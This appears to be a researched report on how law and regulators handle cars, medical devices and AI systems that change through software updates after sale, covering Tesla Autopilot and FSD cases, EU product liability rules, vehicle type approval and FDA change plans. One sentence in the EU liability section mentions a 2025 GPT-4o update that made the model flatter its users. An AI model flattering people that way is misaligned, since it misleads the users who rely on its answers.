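The time-of-manufacture rule made little difference in this case because McGee's car was only a few months old. It would matter much more if the same car hit someone in 2026. The jury would still have to consider the state of the art in 2019, even though Tesla could have added road restrictions through an update at any time since. At a hearing, Bloom described a later Autopilot recall as "a subsequent remedial measure", the kind of evidence Rule 407 restricts. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order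 Denying Motion to Strike*, she had not yet decided whether the victims could use the recall as evidence.

Other courts may get few chances to develop the law, because Tesla has settled similar cases. In June 2026 it settled a lawsuit over a pedestrian's death in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). In September it settled another, avoiding a jury trial about a fatal collision with a parked fire truck and Musk's marketing claims (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). Benavides was the first Autopilot trial in which the victim was a third party (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*), and someone standing beside a parked car is harder to blame than a driver who ignored warnings.

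### How the EU's new rules treat a maker that keeps control

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Injured people don't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to other property and loss of private data. They can't claim for the defective product itself, so an owner whose only complaint is that an HW3 car never drove itself still has to use contract law.

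The directive treats software as a product, even when it runs on a company's servers, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It therefore covers chatbots, but its recitals exclude "information" from the definition of a product, so a chatbot company could argue that dangerous advice is only information. This would be a poor defence of an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users in 2025, because the fault lay in how the model responded rather than in any one answer.

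A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, courts judge this partly by when the product was placed on the market or, if the manufacturer kept control of it afterwards, when that control ended. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, which for a connected car may be ten years or more after the sale.

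Article 7 expressly rules out finding a product defective just because a better product, update or upgrade exists. If an improved emergency brake appears on new cars in 2029, someone injured by a 2027 car still has to show that its brake was less safe than the public could expect.

Article 11 removes a defence that would otherwise protect makers of updated products. A manufacturer normally escapes liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It can't use this defence if the defect came from any of the following while under its control:

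- software, including updates and upgrades
- a connected digital service that the product needs for one of its functions
- a lack of updates or upgrades "necessary to maintain safety"
- a substantial modification

The manufacturer can still argue that the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product was not enough to discover the defect. This defence becomes harder to use as knowledge improves. Countries may exclude it, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the 1985 rules.

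The directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates. A pedestrian injured in a crash caused by a missing security update can claim compensation, but an owner can't use the directive to demand the update beforehand. Under the recitals, the manufacturer is not liable if it sends a safety update and the owner doesn't install it.

### Proof, blame and small print

Injured people rarely know which software version a car was running or what the maker knew about it. Under Article 9, a court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

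A further presumption applies when the technology makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove a defect or its link to the injury. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or the link is likely. According to the European Union's recitals, a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to benefit from this. The company can try to rebut all these presumptions.

A case like Benavides would probably go better for the victims under these rules, at least on compensation. Article 13 does not let a manufacturer pay less because a third party was also at fault, so Tesla would owe the victims the full amount and have to recover McGee's share from him. Under the recitals, a user's lack of concentration is foreseeable, and warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. But European courts usually award much less than American juries and seldom add punitive damages.

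Article 15 bars companies from using contracts, including terms of use, to limit or exclude this liability to the injured person. That addresses Nissenbaum's complaint that software companies claim ownership of their products but disclaim responsibility for what those products do.

### Safety that never existed

The words "necessary to maintain safety" fit some missing updates better than others. If hackers find a way to disable a car's brakes, the maker has to fix the vulnerability to keep the car as safe as it was. The words fit less well in the case of Volvo's EX90. The update that was meant to put its lidar to use never came, so the car never reached the level of safety Volvo had said it would, and there was no such level to maintain.

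The narrower reading of Article 11 is more natural, because the recitals discuss missing updates mainly in connection with security weaknesses and impose no duty to supply upgrades. A victim could still argue for a wider reading, since the article mentions upgrades as well as updates, and an upgrade usually adds something. "Safety" could also mean the level the public is entitled to expect, which may rise while the maker controls the product.

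The meaning of "maintain" may not matter much, though, because the phrase only removes the defence that the defect arose after the product went on the market. If a car lacked a promised safety function from its first day, and that absence made it defective, the defect existed when the maker sold it, so the maker can't use that defence anyway.

The victim still has to prove that the absence made the car defective. Article 7 lets courts consider how the maker presented the product and its ability to acquire new features. If a maker advertises a pedestrian-detection system as working when it is switched off, the advertising is strong evidence that people could expect it to work. If the maker states clearly that the system will arrive next year, the public can hardly expect it sooner. The expectation becomes more reasonable once that year has passed, particularly if the maker kept advertising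 the system.

Even then, the promise doesn't settle the case, because the test is what safety the public at large is entitled to expect, including people who never saw the advertisement. The EX90's other safety systems worked without the lidar, so a court could find the car safe enough. A victim would also have to show that the lidar would probably have prevented the accident. A claim would be much easier if the maker had removed a basic protection and promised to restore it later, because the public expects that protection with or without a promise.

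### Two identical cars

Suppose a carmaker places two identical cars on the EU market, one on 1 December 2026 and the other on 15 December. Both receive the same faulty update on 1 June 2028, and soon afterwards the fault causes each car to injure a pedestrian.

The new directive covers the 15 December car. The carmaker can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale, because it controlled the update. The 1985 directive still covers the 1 December car, and it does not make the carmaker liable if the defect probably arose after the carmaker put the car into circulation, as happened here. The pedestrian might still have a negligence claim under national law, but would have to prove more.

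Whether the old or new rules apply to a car depends on when the maker or importer first supplied that particular car for distribution or use in the EU. A customer who buys from a dealer in February 2027 may therefore get a car that the old rules cover, and have no easy way of knowing.

The older car could come under the new rules if the update was a substantial modification. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, Article 4 requires the update to change the car's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. The update must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. According to the recitals, a substantially modified product counts as new, and a software modification counts as placed on the market when it is made.

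| Update on 1 June 2028 | 1 December car | 15 December car |
|---|---|---|
| Routine repair that accidentally weakens the brakes | Probably the 1985 rules | New rules |
| Unsupervised driving, which the maker assessed before the sale | Probably the 1985 rules | New rules |
| A riskier function that the maker did not foresee | Probably the new rules | New rules |

Under the middle row, a maker that promised unsupervised driving from the start and included it in its risk assessment can argue that the update that finally delivers it is not a substantial modification. Oddly, the promise would then help keep the older car under rules that favour the maker.

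The first row is also open to dispute. A pedestrian could argue that the weaker brakes were an unforeseen change to the car's performance that increased the risk. The definition of substantial modification, taken literally, supports this argument. But that reading would turn almost every dangerous software error into a substantial modification, and Article 11 lists faulty updates and substantial modifications separately. A court would probably look instead at the change the maker intended to make. It would also have to decide how much weight to give the recitals, because Article 21 leaves products already on the market under the old directive and doesn't mention later modifications.

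A substantial modification also restarts the ten-year limit on claims. For the 15 December car, the limit would normally expire in December 2036, but a substantial modification on 1 June 2028 would extend it to June 2038. Within that period, an injured person has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible.

For many road accidents, the choice between the two directives will affect insurers more than pedestrians. EU countries require motor insurance, so the car's insurer will often pay the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. If the law makes that harder for the 1 December car, its insurer bears the loss and drivers eventually pay higher premiums.

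### National laws

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the measures they report. People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so if a country is late, they may have to rely on its old law. Judges must interpret that law as closely to the directive as its wording allows, and a victim who loses out because of the delay may be able to claim against the state.

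Most countries will probably have legislated before an accident in 2028. But a late law could cover only products sold after it took effect, instead of all those placed on the market since 9 December 2026. That would breach the directive and exclude the 15 December car, whose victim might then need a second lawsuit, against the government, to be compensated in full.

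## How vehicle regulators treat a car that changes after sale

Courts usually look at an update after it has hurt someone, but vehicle regulators can step in sooner. Countries differ mainly in whether an official examines new driving software before it reaches the cars. Suppose a carmaker writes an update that lets cars already on the road with a Level 2 system change lanes by themselves on city streets while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The company could release it immediately in the United States, but in the European Union it would first need permission, and possibly a vote by the member states.

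### Release without approval in the United States

NHTSA writes the US safety standards for vehicles, and each maker certifies that its own cars meet them, a system known as self-certification. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but they don't specify how a Level 2 system should change lanes, so an update to that behavior has no federal test to pass. The law does forbid makers from knowingly disabling equipment that a standard requires, so an update can't legally turn off the airbags.

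Self-certification leaves much of the judgment about compliance to the manufacturer, even when the vehicle is unusual. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin and told NHTSA that it had certified them under all applicable standards, although they have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit the same day to find out how far Tesla had relied on deciding that some standards did not apply to the car.

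NHTSA's main power over driving software is to act against defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety. It used this power after Tesla gave some FSD users an update in October 2020 that let their cars roll illegally through certain stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. After meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in early 2022 and used another update to remove the function, which had been in use for about 15 months.

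NHTSA usually starts an investigation with a preliminary evaluation, which it can close or upgrade to an engineering analysis. If it then finds a defect and the company won't issue a recall, a panel considers whether to force one, as E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* explains. Most companies agree to a recall before that happens.

### How a recall works when the repair is software

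A recall is a legal procedure and does not always require owners to bring their cars in. Once a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it has five working days to report the defect to NHTSA. It must also write to the owners, repair the cars free of charge, and report each quarter how many it has repaired. If the repair is a software change, the manufacturer sends an over-the-air update and counts the cars that install it, and owners can receive the letter long after their cars have been repaired.

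A software update reaches far more cars than a workshop recall does. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) covers Tesla's recall of Autopilot. For comparison, NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) covers a Tesla recall for software that might not detect an unlatched bonnet, and its *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967* (2026) covers a Tesla recall for airbags that might tear, which software presumably can't fix.

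| Recall | Cars | Share repaired | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot controls | 2,031,220 | 90% | First quarterly report |
| Autopilot controls | 2,031,220 | 98.8% | Eight quarterly reports |
| Unlatched bonnet | 1,849,638 | 99.3% | Eight quarterly reports |
| Torn airbags | 487 | 25% | First quarterly report |
| Torn airbags | 487 | 75% | Six quarterly reports |

A company can also send a repair without calling it a recall, and NHTSA sometimes accepts this. It closed its investigation of Tesla's Smart Summon after recording 159 incidents, all with minor damage and no injuries. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* reports that the agency considered six updates an adequate response and that Tesla issued no recall. This approach is sensible for minor damage, but a formal recall matters for more dangerous defects because without one the company has no duty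 to write to owners or to publish how many cars have the repair.

### The Autopilot recall and the inquiry into it

The largest test of recall by update began with crashes in which drivers had trusted Autopilot too much. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes. Investigators set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. In 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally turned off automatic steering. Foreseeable misuse appears to have contributed to at least 13 fatal crashes.

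On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US cars equipped with Autopilot. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the changes in the update:

- an optional setting that made steering and cruise control switch off together, so that a driver who nudged the wheel would notice that the car had stopped steering
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
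- closer monitoring just after the driver turned Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings
- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y

NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened another the same day to examine whether the recall had worked. It already knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, though NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) records no injuries in them. When the agency's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began under the old and new software. The optional setting was off by default in cars that received it as an update, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla had sent separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes, and NHTSA asked why these were not part of the recall.

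Twenty crashes in about four months do not prove that the recall failed, because two million cars travel a long way in that time and no warning system prevents every crash. A fair test would compare crashes per mile with and without the update. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage needed to do this, but it had apparently published no conclusion by early December 2026, so the public still has no official answer on whether the update made drivers pay more attention. The 98.8% completion figure shows only how many cars have the new software.

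### The investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA has opened several investigations of FSD since October 2024. Two important ones were still open at their last reported stage.

| Subject | Opened | Incidents | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor visibility | October 2024 | Nine crashes, one fatal | Engineering analysis, with questions to Tesla in July 2026 |
| Traffic violations | October 2025 | About 80 reports | Preliminary evaluation in September 2026 |

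The visibility case concerns software that should detect when glare, fog or dust is blinding the cameras and warn the driver. Tesla introduced the software in 2021, when it stopped using radar. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that in the crashes reviewed, the system warned the driver only immediately before impact or not at all. Tesla began work on a better version in June 2024, the day after it reported one of the crashes, which had killed someone in November 2023, to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the new version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA upgraded the case, which involves 3.2 million cars, to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026 (NHTSA, 2026).

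Some of NHTSA's questions in July concern updates that may have made things worse. In 2024 Tesla changed a warning that FSD's performance was degraded from red to yellow and removed its chime. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for the reasons and any tests of how the change affected drivers. It also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", and for Tesla's view of 15 public statements, including Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". For each relevant update, Tesla had to state whether it intended to file a recall and, if not, why. Its answers were due on 12 August, and an incomplete reply could cost it up to $139 million.

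NHTSA's investigation of traffic violations covers 2,882,566 Teslas, according to its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). It started with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries (Reuters, 2025). Some cars stopped at a red light and then drove into the junction while the light was still red, which a supervising driver would be unlikely to expect. 新浪网's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese overview of the cases, reports that officials could reproduce the fault at one junction in Maryland and that Tesla changed its software for that junction. NHTSA later added level crossings to the investigation.

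NHTSA struggles to keep up with changing software. It gave Tesla until 13 April 2026 to submit part of its answers on traffic violations, six months after opening the case (NHTSA, 2026). Tesla has since released version 15, so investigators are partly studying software that many cars no longer run. NHTSA has had to revisit Waymo's repairs as well as Tesla's. In November 2026 it opened an inquiry into Waymo's software fix for violations around school buses, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon*.

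### Regulation 156: approving the way a company updates

The EU, Japan and many other countries use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle design before cars built to it are sold. They base much of it on shared UN regulations. An update can change a car so that it no longer matches the approved design, and UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, addresses this. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024.

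The authority first audits how the company manages updates. The company must be able to show which software is in which car, check that a new version works with the car's other parts, and judge whether it affects anything the authority approved. If the process passes, the company gets a certificate valid for up to three years.

The regulation also links a car's software to its approval through an identifier called RXSWIN, where X is the number of the relevant UN regulation. For example, the identifier for driver assistance under Regulation 171 represents all the software that matters to that approval. An inspector can read the identifier from the car, or check the software versions against the maker's declaration, and compare the result with the approval.

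The lane-changing update would go through these steps:

1. The company's engineers compare the new version with the approved one and find that it changes an approved function.
2. The company asks the authority to extend the approval, and supplies its evidence.
3. The authority examines the evidence, tests the car if it wants to, and grants or refuses the extension.
4. If it agrees, the company gives the software a new identifier.
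5. The company tells owners what will change and sends the update. If the installation fails, the car must return to the old version or stay in a safe state.

An update that only repairs the radio skips steps two to four. The company records its reasoning and sends the software.

The weak point is the first step, because the company itself decides whether an approved function has changed. That is easy to judge for a new lane-changing feature but much harder for a retrained neural network, because retraining leaves the list of functions the same. The authority can inspect the company's records later, but it doesn't check every update, and a company that wants to avoid a delay has an incentive to call a change minor.

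### Regulation 171 and the vote on Tesla's system

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets out what a Level 2 system may do. The car has to monitor whether the driver is paying attention, escalate its warnings within seconds and stop if the driver still doesn't respond. The manufacturer must report safety-related events to the authority after the sale and must not mislead customers about what the system can do. US federal standards have no equivalent.

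Tesla's FSD does not fully comply with this regulation. In late 2025 Tesla said the rules did not yet cover, for example, lane changes that the system starts while the driver's hands are off the wheel. It therefore used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, which exempts new technology that is at least as safe as the rules require. *Tesla Assisted Driving*, a German news report by Jakobi, reports that the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted a provisional approval on 10 April 2026. A provisional approval is valid only in the country that grants it, but other countries may recognise it, and about a dozen EU countries now allow the system. The system runs on HW4, so the approval does not help European owners of HW3 cars.

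EU-wide approval of Tesla's assisted-driving system needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the deciding committee had discussed the system at two meetings without voting. *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (The Star, 2026) reports the latest postponement, to 15 December 2026. If the countries reject the system, the national approvals lapse after six months.

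France had been one of the main critics, but on 4 December its transport minister announced that France would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). France and Germany together have about a third of the EU's population, so a proposal that lost both would have almost no votes to spare. Germany had not recognised the Dutch approval by early December.

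The objections changed the product. Drivers could originally let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. Tesla cut this to 10%, and the setting now returns to zero each time the car starts. Above 130 km/h drivers must hold the wheel, and warnings about inattention come earlier. In October Tesla also dropped the name Full Self-Driving in Europe and now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving. California needed more than three years of proceedings to change Tesla's marketing. European officials had more leverage because Tesla needed their approval before it could sell the function.

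Europe has not shown the system to be safe. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, complained in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving in cities across the EU on the basis of a single national approval. That is a fair criticism of how little the public can check. Twelve countries have recognised the Dutch decision, but this is weaker evidence of safety than twelve separate investigations would be.

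### China's rules on updates and public testing

China regulates updates according to what they change. A company must notify the industry ministry of every update campaign, under a filing system that began in 2022 and that two government bodies tightened in February 2025. If an update changes the car's safety performance, the company must also submit test evidence, and if it changes approved technical details, the company must first get the approval amended. An update that adds automated driving at Level 3 or above needs the ministry's permission. The lane-changing update stays at Level 2, so its maker would have to supply evidence and perhaps get the approval amended.

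When an update repairs a defect, the company files it with the market regulator as a recall, and the 2025 notice forbids companies to use ordinary updates to hide defects. In principle, these rules prevent the practice NHTSA keeps asking Tesla about, in which some safety repairs arrive outside a recall, but they still depend on the company admitting that the fault is a defect.

In March 2025, three people died when a Xiaomi SU7 crashed moments after its driver-assistance system had been steering. The next month, the ministry called in about 60 carmakers. According to reports of the meeting, it told them to stop advertising driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving" and to stop testing unfinished versions on thousands of volunteer owners. It also told them to send updates less often and test them more thoroughly.

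Since 1 January 2026, new vehicle types in China have also had to meet a mandatory national standard for software updates, GB 44496, which resembles UN Regulation 156. In September 2025 China's industry ministry published a draft standard for driver-assistance systems, which it plans to apply from 2027.

In China, Tesla had to wait for approval before releasing FSD, but the rules did not stop it from selling the package in the meantime. Before release, Tesla tested FSD on the HW4 cars of several hundred employees, who first had to pass a training course, 新浪网 reports. The company began sending it to some customers' cars on 4 December 2026. Some owners had said in September that they paid a year and a half earlier and had received no new functions.

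### Britain's answerable company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers cars that drive themselves without supervision. The lane-changing update would fall outside its authorisation system because it is still driver assistance. If a later update removed the need for supervision, the car would first need authorisation, which the government could grant only if satisfied that the car can drive safely and legally by itself. The safety principles behind that test must aim for such cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

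Each authorisation names a company, the authorised self-driving entity, which will usually be the carmaker or the software developer. The company must be of good repute, have enough money, and ensure that the car continues to pass the test while it is authorised. If an update makes the car run red lights, the regulator can fine the company, order it to put things right, or suspend the authorisation. The person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drove while the system was in control, but they must still take over when the car properly prompts them to.

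The Act thus removes much of the moral crumple zone. An injured person can also claim quickly, because under an earlier law, from 2018, the car's insurer pays first and can then pursue the manufacturer. Owners must still install software updates that they know, or ought to know, are critical to safety. If an owner fails to do so, the insurer may refuse to pay for that owner's own injuries.

The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody knows yet how strictly a regulator will use these powers. More fundamentally, the Act applies only once a company asks for authorisation. If a maker keeps its system at Level 2, the driver remains responsible, however capable the system becomes. The Act does make it an offence to market such a system in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself.

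### Promises that no vehicle regulator enforces

None of these systems requires a company to deliver an improvement it has promised. NHTSA can order the repair of a dangerous defect, but an HW3 car isn't dangerous just because it never drives unsupervised. A UN type approval covers the functions a car has, and Chinese regulators examine an update only when a company submits one. In Britain, a company must keep an authorised car safe, which may well require years of updates, but it has no duty to seek authorisation. If the regulator withdraws an authorisation, the owner loses the function and has to seek compensation under contract law.

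There is good reason not to make safety regulators enforce promises of future features. An order to deliver unsupervised driving by a certain date would push a carmaker to release the software before it was ready. Refunds and price reductions put the cost on the seller without that danger.

Prior approval can make a promise harder to enforce, because the seller can blame the regulator for delays. In January 2026 Musk predicted that Europe and China would approve FSD the following month, 刘 reports. In December he predicted that both would approve it by the end of that month. Customers can't easily tell how much of such a delay is due to the regulator and how much to inadequate software, unless the regulator publishes when the company applied and what it had to change.

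### Whether prior approval delays safety repairs

Carmakers object that approval takes time, and that people can be hurt while a finished repair awaits approval. A hypothetical fleet of a million cars, each driven 30 miles a day, covers 1.8 billion miles in 60 days. If a fault causes one serious crash every 100 million miles, a 60-day wait for the repair would lead to about 18 serious crashes.

The same arithmetic applies to an update that introduces such a fault. If nobody notices it for a year, it causes about 110 crashes. On these figures, a 60-day review of every update would be worthwhile only if it caught a fault of this kind in at least one update in six, which seems too optimistic for small repairs. For a large new function the case for review is much stronger, because the risk of a new fault is higher and waiting usually costs less. (Tesla would dispute the last point, since it argues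 that FSD itself prevents crashes.)

Regulation 156 already makes roughly this distinction. A repair that restores the behaviour the authority approved can normally go out without an extension, and the company can often turn off a dangerous function while it works on a permanent fix. A repair that also changes how an approved function works does face a delay, and an authority short of engineers may take months over it.

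American experience also suggests that officials are often not the cause of slow repairs. Tesla needed no permission to improve its warnings about poor visibility, yet it began work on the update seven months after the fatal crash. A reasonable rule would let companies immediately send any update that only restricts a driving function or strengthens a warning, for example by adding a chime, provided they tell the authority within a few days. Updates that extend a function or weaken a warning would need approval first.

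## How medical-device and AI rules handle changes after release

In Europe, a carmaker has to ask permission each time it wants to change an approved driving function. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a medical-device manufacturer describe future changes when it first applies, and authorises them together with the device. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, contains a looser version of this idea. Newer rules for the largest AI models mostly require companies to report a change when they make it.

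### Approving changes in advance

The FDA traditionally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A manufacturer that wants to change a device significantly generally has to apply again. This works for a hip implant but works poorly for AI software. A model that reads scans can lose accuracy when hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients, and the usual remedy is to retrain it.

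A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer do this without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its guidance for devices that use AI, recommends that a plan have three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, including the results it must achieve
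- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device application. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a review article, explains that an authorised plan does not leave the manufacturer free to let the software keep learning by itself, market it for new purposes or replace the model at will.

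Changes outside the plan follow the ordinary rule. The manufacturer must apply to the FDA before releasing any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and it can record smaller changes in its own files. Significant changes to the plan itself also need the FDA's agreement. A company that releases a significant change without FDA authorization is selling an illegal device, and the FDA can send a warning letter, press for a recall or go to court.

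### An example with a new scanner

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible lung cancers on CT scans for a radiologist to check. The FDA has authorised it for three makes of scanner, with a plan that lets the company retrain it for a fourth. The protocol could work like this:

1. The company collects scans from the new scanners at several hospitals. It sets aside a test set that includes 400 scans showing cancer, and keeps those patients out of the training data.
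2. It retrains the model and then freezes it.
3. The frozen model must find at least 90% of the cancers on the new scanners, after allowing for chance. It must not raise more false alarms than the old version, or find noticeably fewer cancers on the three older makes.
4. If the model passes, the company updates the instructions, tells hospitals what has changed and releases the new version.
5. If it misses any target, the company records the failure and halts the release. Hospitals keep the old version and don't use it on the new scanners.

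To allow for chance, the company can calculate a 95% confidence interval and require its lower end to be above 90%. If the model finds a share p of n cancers, the lower end is roughly:

p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

A model that finds 376 of the 400 cancers scores 94%. It passes because the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, about 91.7%, is above the floor. A model that finds 366 scores 91.5%, which is also above the floor, but the lower end of its interval is about 88.8%, so the company has to halt the release.

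The protocol also needs to limit how many times the company can retrain and retest the model. A model that really finds only 90% of cancers has about a 2.5% chance of passing this test by luck. If the company retrains it ten times without improving it, and tests each version on new patients, there is about a 22% chance that at least one version passes. Reusing the same 400 scans would be worse, because engineers could gradually adapt the model to them.

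Under the plan, the company could not use the software on MRI scans or on children, or have it report results without a radiologist. Those changes would alter what the device is for, so the company would have to apply again.

Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, was retrained after its release. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the retrained version had to meet the statistical targets set for the original device, and that no patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The developers also had to show that it did no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

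A plan needs to compare each new version with both the previous version and a fixed floor. If it compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a drop of one percentage point each time, five updates could lower accuracy by five points without breaking the rule. A fixed floor prevents this. But with only a fixed floor, a device could decline from excellent to acceptable, and a good average could hide a loss for a small group of patients.

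### Few devices have a plan

Most manufacturers don't use predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity and suspect there are barriers that nobody has yet identified. Some manufacturers may have no significant changes in mind, or may find it easier to apply again every few years than to predict what they will need.

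*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review with data to April 2026, gives a higher total of 170 devices with plans. That figure covers every medical field and apparently includes devices without AI. In radiology, which has by far the most AI devices, 34 of the 870 devices the review counted had plans, or about 4%. The FDA cleared 22 of those 34 in 2025, so the number is growing.

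The public can see only part of these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 90% of the plans in the first study listed the changes, 83% mentioned a testing protocol and 72% mentioned an impact assessment. In the radiology review, public summaries scored an average of five out of eight for completeness. None described continuous monitoring of the device or a fall in performance that would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain such triggers, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the software can't check.

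A plan governs the changes a manufacturer decides to make to a device, but it may do little about a device that needs a change and doesn't get one. The FDA's other safeguards don't fill this gap. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, points out that the agency's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in performance, because that isn't a reportable event.

### Updates that clinicians can't follow

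An update can pass every test in the protocol and still cause mistakes, because the tests don't measure how doctors use the software. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), the philosopher Joshua Hatherley describes a problem he calls "update opacity", in which even an expert can't tell why the current version of a model answers the same input differently from an earlier one.

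Suppose a doctor enters a patient's symptoms and history into a diagnostic system and gets a diagnosis. After an update, the system gives a different diagnosis for a second patient who is identical in every relevant respect. The new version is probably better on average, but it may still be wrong about this patient. The doctor now has to decide how much to trust the new diagnosis over her own judgement and the earlier version's diagnosis.

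An update can undo what a doctor has learned about when to trust a system, as it can for a driver. For example, a radiologist might use a model that misreads 100 of 1,000 scans. She knows its weaknesses and catches 80 of the errors, so 20 get through. An update then reduces the errors to 60, but 30 of those are in scans the old version read correctly. If she still catches 80% of the familiar errors but only 20% of the new ones, 6 + 24 = 30 errors get through. The software has improved, but patients are worse off until she learns its new weaknesses. If she then catches 80% of all the errors, only 12 will get through.

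These numbers are invented, but Hatherley cites an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues that found the same pattern of a sharp drop after an update followed by recovery. Its participants were online workers doing an artificial task, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in hospitals. Hatherley also claims that doctors recover more slowly when they can't see how the model's reasoning has changed, which is plausible but still lacks direct evidence.

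Hatherley considers the objection that this is a double standard, since human experts also change their minds and medical guidelines change every few years. He replies that a colleague can answer questions about why her advice has changed, and that one system can influence millions of decisions. The point about scale is more convincing, because a doctor who changes her mind affects only her own patients, whereas an update can change readings in hundreds of hospitals overnight. The point about colleagues is weaker because people don't always explain their own reasoning accurately.

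Developers could measure part of the problem with a compatibility score, which is the percentage of the old version's correct results that the new version also gets right. In the example above, the old version read 900 scans correctly and the new one reads 870 of those correctly, so the score is 96.7%. A plan could set a minimum for this score alongside the accuracy floor. But too high a minimum would block useful updates, because a better model will usually make some new mistakes.

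Developers could also give doctors an "update card" that describes changes in performance and known limitations. Hatherley doubts that such general information would help with a particular patient, and producing it would be impractical for a system that changes every other day. But a short notice would at least warn the radiologist to be more careful for a few weeks. Many doctors may not get one, because of the first study's plans that described how the manufacturer would notify users, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions and only 33% put a notice in the software itself.

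### The AI Act's test for a changed system

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI that employers use to screen job applicants, AI that decides on access to education, and AI in regulated products such as many medical devices. These duties largely don't apply to cars because cars have their own approval rules. Before selling a high-risk system, the company that supplies it, called the provider, must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements including accuracy, data and human oversight.

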